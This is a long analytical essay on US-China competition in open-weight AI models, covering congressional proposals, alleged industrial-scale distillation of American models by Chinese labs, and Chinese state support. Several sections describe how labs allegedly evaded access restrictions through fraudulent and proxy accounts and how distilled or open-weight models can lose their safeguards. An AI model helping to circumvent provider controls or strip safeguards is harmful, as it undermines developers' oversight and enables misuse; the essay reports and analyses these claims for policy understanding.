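American companies do publish open-weight models. Reuters names Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines. In April, Chan listed Nemotron, Google DeepMind's Gemma series, and OpenAI's OSS models. He called these exceptions, because American developers generally have less reason to release strong open-weight models.

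They are not all direct rivals to the big Chinese models. Hedlin points out that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others can run on a personal device, and links to Muse Glimmer as an example of the latter. A small model may suit a phone, or a company that wants fast answers to simple questions, but it probably couldn't replace Kimi K3 at reviewing code.

Hosts set their own prices for these models, based largely on how much computing and memory each one needs. An American model becomes expensive to serve if a customer needs a larger one to match a smaller or more efficient Chinese model, but American models are not inherently expensive.

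Licences also differ, but not along national lines. OpenAI released its OSS models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use with few conditions. Meta's own licence for Llama, its earlier open-weight family, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. In the foreword, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee treat similar terms in new Chinese licences as a sign that cheap adoption is turning into costly dependence. That may be true, but Meta had used such a condition years earlier.

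According to Chan, Llama was once the industry standard for open models, but Qwen has since overtaken it in popularity. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, argues that the United States has lost its lead in performance and adoption and is on course to fall further behind.

### Why the best American models stay closed

American developers could probably make the best open-weight models, since they already make the best closed ones. But releasing the weights would cost them sales, because any cloud company could then run an Anthropic model, for example, and charge less than Anthropic does. Chan told the committee that American companies had earned far more direct revenue from their models than Chinese companies had.

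American companies also have more spending to recover. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years. Not all of the American money goes on training models, but investors will expect a return on it, which is harder to earn if the companies give away their best product.

The American companies that release open-weight models often make their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips that run almost any model, so it gains when more companies run their own. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. According to Global Times, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter in July warning lawmakers against "premature restrictions" on open models. Two dozen companies and groups signed it,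 including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. A company that sells chips or cloud services can support open weights without giving up its main source of income, which would be much harder for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Security is the other reason to keep weights private. A developer can block abusive customers from a closed model, or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* describes how the American government and industry are still arguing about whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models.

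### The chairmen's proposed initiative

The House Select Committee on the CCP says in its press release that the committees also examined whether federal strategy did enough to keep American companies from having to choose between "expensive or proprietary" American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. They address this in their first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", which includes the American open-weight initiative that Smalley lists among the 12 proposals.

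According to Reuters, the initiative has two main parts. The Trump administration would give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, and it would direct government agencies to use their products. The chairmen argue that this would raise private companies' confidence in American models.

Judging by the contents page, this group takes up only about a page, compared with about three for the recommendations on tracking which models are in use and about five for those on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. If the second finding is right that companies choose Chinese models because there is no good American equivalent, this group is probably the most important, and it is among the least developed.

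A separate bill, the CREATE AI Act, would offer another route to federal computing by establishing a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. A House committee voted 29 to 0 to advance it on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill has 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, so shared public computing has support well beyond the two chairmen. But a resource for researchers would not necessarily let a startup train a large commercial model and keep improving it.

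### The September bill

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act deals more directly with American open models. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced it on August 27, 2026, as H.R. 10152, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), a bill-tracking page. A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed it five days later. Global Times wrote that Congress had "advanced" the bill, which is accurate but makes it sound further along than it was. The full committee, the House and the Senate still had to consider it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

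According to the sponsor's account, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to using American open models, work with companies and startups, and develop policies to help. The department would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including risks to personal data, supply chains and accuracy. It would publish a comparison of foreign and American models by adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

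That comparison could be the most useful part of the bill. A regular public comparison with a stated method would be much better evidence than an unnamed ranking, and companies could use it to choose a model. The sponsor's summary doesn't mention money or computing power for developers, so the bill would do little on its own to make American models better or cheaper.

The bill's definition of a "qualified" model could also cover a renamed Chinese one. The summary defines a qualified model as one that US persons developed and made available, and excludes models from covered nations or companies those nations control. But an American startup could fine-tune Kimi, which Moonshot trained, then rename it and publish the weights. The startup would have released the model and done some of the development. If the final law doesn't specify how much of the development must be American, Commerce could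 end up promoting a Chinese model as American.

### Would public support close the gap?

Computing is expensive, but a public program wouldn't have to match the industry's spending. Suppose the government lent one developer 10,000 AI chips for a year, at the same assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour:

10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours = about $175 million

That is less than a thirtieth of one percent of the $650 billion that the four big companies planned to spend in 2026. The largest American data centers have hundreds of thousands of such chips, so a developer with 10,000 would be unlikely to catch OpenAI. But it would only need to catch the best Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have also had limited computing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly says in The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* that China stays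 close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints".

If Chinese developers did so well with fewer chips, a lack of chips can't be the main reason American open-weight models are worse. Distillation may have helped them, but Chan told the committee that it didn't fully explain their progress and that they had also made innovations of their own. A publicly supported developer would need people who could do similar work, and the big closed companies can pay those people very well. Public computing would remove one cost for an American startup, but it wouldn't give the startup a way to earn money from a model it gave away.

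Government purchasing is supposed to help with that, but agencies can download open weights for free, just as Airbnb can. If an agency ran Nemotron through a cloud provider, most of its money would go to the provider. To support the developer, the government would have to buy something else from that company, such as maintenance, customization or the next version. Purchasing might also persuade cautious companies that an American model was safe to adopt. It would have less influence on a company like DoorDash, which tests models on its own work and picks the one that performs best for the price.

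Supporters argue that the government should act anyway, because otherwise it would leave the market to China. Uren wants the United States to start its own supply of open-weight models rather than just obstruct the Chinese supply. The ATOM Project wants several American laboratories working on open models, so that the effort doesn't depend on one. Chan suggested giving existing developers financial or other incentives to support open models alongside their closed ones. A company that chose an American model would also avoid any risks specific to Chinese models that turn out to be real.

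There are good arguments on the other side. AI companies are already raising enormous sums, and taxpayers could end up paying for models that Meta or Nvidia would have released anyway. Agencies might have to use a worse model for the sake of industrial policy, and the $5 failures in the example above could then be mistakes in benefit claims. Global Times accuses Washington of replacing market competition with political intervention, though that criticism is weaker because China's State Council has itself directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem.

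Some proposals rely more on law than on spending. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open-weight systems would give other countries the lead in them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor", which usually means legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. That would cost taxpayers little and might persuade developers that keep their models closed mainly for fear of lawsuits, but it wouldn't persuade those that do so because they earn more that way.

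The incentives Chan suggests could work faster if the government paid closed developers to release the weights of older models. If the gap that the UK institute measured in cyber skills held more generally, an American developer could roughly match the Chinese ones, without any new training, by publishing a closed model's weights about six months after its release. The government would have to cover the lost sales, which could be expensive because many customers would be satisfied with a free six-month-old model. It would also have to accept that anyone, including Chinese developers and criminals, could download the model. Hedlin warns that users can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models with little effort.

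## The charge that Chinese models were copied from American ones

The chairmen say in their third finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers took from American models. There is good evidence that Chinese developers collected answers from those models on a large scale and against their owners' terms. There is much less evidence about how much the answers improved the Chinese models, though American officials often write as if proving the collection also proved how much it helped.

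### How one model learns from another

Suppose a developer is using distillation to make its model better at refund disputes, and has saved a stronger model's answers to 100,000 questions. Each question and its answer become a training example. The developer's model is given the question and predicts the saved answer one token at a time. When it gives the next token in the saved answer too low a probability, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise that probability. Eventually the model's answers to refund questions outside the training examples resemble the stronger model's.

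Distillation originally had a stricter meaning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that in the 2015 method, the student model learned to match the probabilities its teacher gave to different outputs. The APIs of closed models don't reveal enough for that, so outsiders have to train on the text alone. Because the teacher's weights never leave its owner's servers, this kind of copying is closer to learning from a rival's answers than to taking its files.

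A model trained on another model's answers improves more when those answers include the working. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, on answers from three American closed models. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a much harder mathematics test.

| What the small model trained on | GSM8K score | MATH score |
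|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's worked answers | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's worked answers | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's worked answers | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training the small model on worked answers instead of final answers alone added about 50 points to its score on the easy test, but only one to five on the hard one. The 50-point gain may overstate how much mathematics it learned. Its starting score was below 1 percent, which suggests that it barely knew how to set out an answer, and it could have learned that from almost any good examples. Kimi K3 is a far larger and better model, so these results can't show how much it would gain from Claude's answers.

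A developer can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or to grade its own model's attempts. These methods transfer only what the developer asks about. If none of the questions concern biological weapons, the new model's training data will contain no examples of the stronger one refusing to help with them. This is one reason to take seriously Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

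### What the answers don't supply

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch would take about 1.2 million hours of chip time, while distilling one would take about 622 hours, roughly 1,900 times less. But 622 hours is far too little to teach a model of that size language and general knowledge, so the distilled model almost certainly started from a base model that someone had already trained using much more chip time.

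Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The attempts need to come from the model being trained, because it has to learn from its own mistakes, so a developer can't buy Claude's answers instead. Lambert notes that producing the attempts takes most of the computing in this stage.

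Distillation can help reinforcement learning get started, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, but it isn't essential even for that. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra notes that DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model without any distilled examples. The method worked, though less efficiently and with some odd results. The researcher says the harder problems are usually building varied practice tasks and checking answers reliably.

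*Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Hugging Face, describes some of the other work that goes into a leading Chinese model. Moonshot trained the base model in four stages on progressively longer texts, then fine-tuned it. It used reinforcement learning to make nine specialized versions and combined those into one through ordinary distillation between its own models. The notes draw on Moonshot's technical report, which would be unlikely to mention any answers Moonshot had obtained from Claude in breach of Claude's terms.

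### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory released on September 8. The agencies name six companies and list the American models each one used. Z.AI is the name Zhipu uses abroad.

| Company | Period | American models listed | Chinese models said to have benefited |
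|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano and GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
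| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus | Not specified here |

The agencies say the six together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". The six got around the American companies' restrictions on use from China by using accounts, cloud services and resellers that hid who the real customer was.

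The agencies also write that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word that way, they left a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know. Knowing about it is also a weaker charge than ordering it.

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which aren't enough to establish it. A company could put great effort into collecting answers that made its model only slightly better, or collect relatively few that helped a lot. The agencies also say that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced costs, but they give no figures for either. They may have better evidence that remains secret, such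 as internal messages or training records.

### Dates that don't fit

A more basic problem with the DeepSeek list is that most of the models that supposedly helped to train V3 and R1 came out after them. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| DeepSeek release | Listed American models that became available since the previous release |
|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
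| R1, January 2025 | None |
| V3 update, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews; Claude Sonnet 4, six days before the update |
| V3.1, August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never released models with exactly those names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. So at least nine of the 12 listed models came out after the original R1.

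Later versions probably explain much of this. The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models, as people often do with Qwen. But later versions don't explain the dates. The agencies say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Either the campaign went on longer than they say, or they put some models on the wrong list.

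MiniMax's entry has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Google released Gemini 3 Pro a few weeks after MiniMax released M2. Moonshot's entry includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's Apache-licensed open-weight models. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on the answers without a fraudulent account or an OpenAI API. Nano Banana is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, so the agencies seem to have listed one model twice.

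These look more like careless editing than invention, and they don't show that the campaigns never happened. But they matter for the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) describes that figure as the reason markets came to believe a frontier model could be cheap. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

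The figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 technical report, which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2. It covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek said at the time that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it isn't the full cost of creating the model. But no model released in 2025 could have contributed to that run, which leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini as possible sources.

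Buying the answers might not have cost much either. At $15 per million tokens, the price assumed for a closed model in the Airbnb example, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens to double its $5.6 million bill. The agencies mention only "billions" for all six companies. The bill also leaves out a larger amount, which is what OpenAI spent to make a model that could give those answers, but a customer's costs don't normally include its supplier's research budget.

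### What the American companies saw

Anthropic published more specific evidence in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or less than 1 percent.

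Anthropic said it had linked the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, a pattern that is hard to explain innocently. However, outsiders can't inspect the records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It also openly uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips.

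Moonshot and MiniMax asked Claude for help with coding and with using software tools. DeepSeek asked it to grade answers and to write alternatives to politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept. DeepSeek was using those alternatives to train its own model to avoid topics that Beijing dislikes.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Google has also publicly described attempts to extract its models' abilities, but as a worldwide problem that also involves researchers. In his April testimony, Mahmood cited a paper in which DeepSeek said it had used external data to improve R1. "External data" could mean many things, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's account records.

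### The White House accuses Moonshot

The White House took up the charge on April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. The memorandum, which Asia Times quoted, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. The wording is careful, because a model can appear equal on tests without being equal in use. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

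Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that an internal Moonshot platform could "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection." He published no supporting data. The September advisory repeated the claim and added that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable 5, but gave no amount.

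Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia systems in Thailand that American rules bar Chinese companies from buying (Nusca, 2026, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’ problem*). That accusation slightly weakens the argument that distillation explains K3. If Moonshot had some of the world's best chips, it could have done more of the training that distillation can't replace.

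According to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a leading model. This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, since Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable came out. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers near the end, when fine-tuning its existing base model. MiniMax's 24-hour switch shows how fast a prepared company can start collecting answers from a new model.

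According to the same post, people found that the two models gave similar answers to the same questions. That proves little, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any developer that collects web pages will train on some of it.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave Beijing's fullest reply on July 27. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the spokesperson says the accusations lack evidence and legal backing. The spokesperson also points to the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and accuses Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

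The last point is at least partly true. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of Inkling, its open-weight model. But Thinking Machines could do this legally, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models. There would be a double standard only if American companies had also broken Moonshot's terms.

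The White House doesn't object to all distillation. Kratsios has said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This distinction lets the administration defend open-weight models while accusing Moonshot, but it means officials have to show how a particular developer got its training data.

### How much of the progress came from distillation?

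Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compared this with the 20 billion tokens that he and his colleagues had used to fine-tune an open model, and concluded that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

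The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. The agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" would also fit an average of about 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, the two companies would have collected about 16 billion tokens from Claude, less than Lambert's own set. Exchanges about coding tend to be long, so his assumption may be more accurate, but the agencies' wording is too vague to tell. Neither total includes accounts that Anthropic missed.

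Even if we knew the exact number of tokens, we wouldn't know how much they helped. Lambert notes that answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. He doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later-stage training. The Zyphra researcher thinks that losing access to American models wouldn't slow those companies very much. Both work for organizations that train on other models' outputs, so they have experience with the method and some reason to defend it.

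The effect probably varies between companies. After visiting Chinese laboratories, the investor and writer Kevin Xu argued in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that independent developers rely more on distillation because they lack good data. A developer inside a large technology company can use data from the parent's other businesses. Xu noted that Anthropic hadn't caught the large companies distilling, but the agencies' later accusation against Alibaba makes that point partly out of date. Still, his argument gives some reason to expect that Qwen, the model Airbnb uses, depends less on distillation than Kimi does.

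To measure the contribution properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results. American defenses may provide a rougher test. The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If this works and Chinese models fall further behind soon afterwards, the claim that distillation is the core will look stronger, although tighter chip controls could also cause them to fall behind.

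For now, the most reasonable view is that distillation has helped some Chinese developers catch up faster, especially in coding and software tool use, but that they still needed strong base models and engineers who could improve them. Anthropic's claim that these developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American capabilities fits this view. The agencies' use of the word "core" goes beyond the public evidence.

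### Training data that American companies sell

The third finding also includes a charge against American businesses. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write examples and check a model's work. They also build practice environments, such as a simulated office with files and software, where a model can attempt real tasks. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that, by one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75 percent of this market.

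Forbes reported in August that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, that figure came from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who would know the market but may also want to make it look large or embarrass competitors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the figure covers more than practice environments, for which there is no separate estimate. The figure is unaudited, though its order of magnitude is plausible, and the six laboratories aren't necessarily the six in the advisory.

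If the $500 million figure is even roughly right, these purchases cost far more than the answers that Anthropic detected. At $15 per million tokens, Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, or just over 1 percent of $500 million. The comparison makes it hard to credit all of the progress to distillation, although a developer might distill because the answers are worth much more than their price. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Dagher cites, wrote that environments from Surge "played a huge part" in improving models from Moonshot and Z.AI.

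Developers can also use distillation in place of buying data, or the reverse. The Zyphra researcher says American developers distill from human experts, whom they pay through companies like Mercor, while Chinese developers distill from the resulting models because that is cheaper. If American companies blocked distillation completely, Chinese developers might buy more expert data from the United States or from China's less developed data industry.

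American law does little to prevent the sales. Since 2025, a Justice Department program has restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China, but it excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it doesn't cover most expert-written training data. Dagher wants the president to extend the program to training data and argues that the extension would be fairly easy to enforce because the sellers have few customers.

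Companies that sell AI training data disagree about selling it to Chinese developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 to attract clients that include Chinese developers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, published on the Russian business site rb.ru, reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI have since criticized Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping those customers copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

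### What it means for a company that downloads the model

When Moonshot takes answers from Claude through a false account, it breaks an agreement or evades a restriction to get something that Anthropic has refused to sell it. Buying a practice environment from an American company does neither, since the seller agrees to the sale and gets paid, though Congress may dislike both practices.

Even then, "theft" is more a political description than a settled legal one. American developers have long forbidden customers to use their models' outputs to build competing products, but Lambert notes that they have taken no action against smaller developers that did so. A breach of these terms can justify closing an account or suing for damages. Using fraudulent accounts might also violate computer fraud laws. A developer could claim that someone had extracted its trade secrets, but that claim would be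 difficult to make because the developer sells the model's answers to millions of people.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash made the false accounts, and a company doesn't break Anthropic's terms just by downloading a model from a developer that broke them. Trade-secret law can apply to someone who uses a secret while knowing that another person obtained it improperly, so the September advisory makes it harder for a user of Kimi to claim it didn't know. But Anthropic would still have to show that Kimi contained one of Anthropic's secrets, and not just an ability to write good code. It would also have to sue companies that may be its customers, such as DoorDash, which runs Kimi alongside Fable.

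The more immediate danger for such companies is political. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering sanctions on Moonshot. Sanctions could also affect products built on its models, such as Anysphere's Composer 2. Under current rules, the government would have no similar reason to act against Moonshot for using data it had bought legally.

An American company can't necessarily avoid the problem by choosing an American model. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, some of Claude's answers may have influenced Kimi, whose answers then helped train Inkling.

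## What Beijing and the Chinese developers are trying to achieve

The Chinese developers gave away many of their models. In their fourth finding, the chairmen call this a "deliberate" Chinese strategy "to expand global dependence". The House Select Committee on the CCP put it more crudely in the title of its press release, accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

The finding combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the Chinese state promotes open models, which its published policies can prove. The second is that the state wants foreigners to depend on them, which is a claim about its aims. The third is that companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot release models for that reason. This could be false even if the other two were true, because a company can accept a subsidy for something it was going to do anyway.

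### What the State Council asked for

In their foreword, as posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen write that China's cabinet, the State Council, directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They are almost certainly referring to the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a policy document published in August 2025. In item 11, the State Council calls for a community "open to the world" and for "internationally influential open-source projects and development tools". It also wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

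The document carries a lot of authority because the State Council addressed it to every provincial government and ministry. But it is a type of document called "opinions", which set goals for officials, and it doesn't require any company to publish a model.

Most of the State Council's document concerns the use of AI inside China. The State Council wants AI agents and the latest smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also calls AI an "international public good" and promises to help poorer countries build their own abilities. The document doesn't mention making anyone dependent on China, but that is weak evidence against such an aim, since a government that had it would be unlikely to announce it.

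The Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), a plan for building up open source, turns the national goal into targets. The city aims to have one or two internationally influential open-source communities by 2027, and it will support platforms that open overseas sites, add other languages and hold events abroad.

The Chinese state clearly promotes open models and wants foreigners to use them, but saying that it wants foreigners to be unable to stop is a further claim. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and few people in Washington would call that a plan to get foreigners addicted.

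### "High-stickiness ecosystem binding"

The chairmen's best evidence that China wants dependence comes from researchers at what the chairmen call "a state academy". According to the chairmen, the researchers wrote that China pairs "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence on its technology. The foreword doesn't name the academy, the researchers or the text, and gives no date. It quotes only those two short phrases from the text. The most important part, the aim of lasting dependence, is the chairmen's summary.

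Without the original, a reader can't tell whether the researchers were recommending a national policy, describing how companies make money or warning against something. "Sticky" is an ordinary business word for a product that customers keep coming back to.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, have used similar language in a commercial sense. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models*, list "ecosystem binding and value-added services" among the ways to earn money from free software. Their examples are Alibaba, which built a free machine-learning tool into its cloud service, and Huawei, whose free AI software helped it sell more of its chips. The article doesn't contain the chairmen's phrase, but it shows how a state researcher might write about "binding" without meaning a plan against American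 companies. Zheng and Li also say that open standards prevent lock-in, and they want the government to respect each company's choice between open and closed models.

Stronger evidence comes from a text with a named author. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhang Huibin, a law professor at a university in southwest China, who argued in June 2026 that countries receiving Chinese open models would "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that came with them. He called this "using technology to carry rules" and thought it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own. The same idea appears in the subtitle of the June 2025 essay *China's AI Gambit* (Liu, 2025), which links open-source technology to setting standards and restructuring the global technology ecosystem.

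These writers want China to gain lasting influence from its models, but they are academics and commentators, not officials. Zhang was writing mainly about developing countries, where a government might adopt Chinese rules along with the software. Using Kimi to review code seems unlikely to lead DoorDash to adopt rules from Beijing.

*Why China's Open-Source Message Wins*, from another think tank, CEPA, explains how a free download could lead to dependence. A country that adopts the model may then need Chinese chips, cloud services, updates or security systems. This could well happen in a country with few suppliers of its own. It applies much less to Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American providers' machines and, of these, would mainly need the updates.

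### What the state pays for

The chairmen say the leading Chinese developers can keep losing large sums because the state supports them through its investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The foreword gives no amounts, and Annex B, on state support, is two pages at most. Figures from other sources show that the support is real but varies widely between companies.

The biggest sums have gone to chips. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* puts the first phase of the national chip fund, which ran from 2014 to 2019, at 139 billion yuan, or about $20 billion. That money may eventually make Chinese models cheaper to train, but it went to the chip industry rather than to companies like Moonshot.

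Zhipu is the clearest example of a developer with state shareholders. In March 2025, it raised about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in funding rounds that included city-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. DeepSeek is nearly the opposite, since its founder's hedge fund paid for its early models.

Part of the government support for computing is cheaper electricity. According to Luong, the provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Data centers there were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, so local officials may have been trying to fill unused capacity as much as to help AI developers.

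Even a large discount on power wouldn't explain the low prices. Luong reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, 75 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at $4.81, although both had the same score on a composite of benchmarks. If electricity made up a fifth of the cost of running a model, halving the power bill would reduce the total by only 10 percent.

Some of the subsidies are purely domestic. The government pays part of the cost when Chinese customers use models because, as Luong explains, they are less willing than customers elsewhere to pay for software. Companies also provide some free computing. ModelScope, a model-sharing site that Alibaba helped to found, says it has given users more than 100 million hours of chip time. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that time would be worth $200 million, though much of it was probably on cheaper chips.

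### Who loses more money

Companies outside China also sell below cost, which makes the practice weaker evidence of a Chinese state plan. The figures below come from the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax and from press reports of what OpenAI told its shareholders.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Net loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2024 | $43 million | $410 million | $9.50 |
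| MiniMax | 2024 | $30.5 million | $465 million | $15 |
| OpenAI | First half of 2025 | $4.3 billion | $13.5 billion | $3 |

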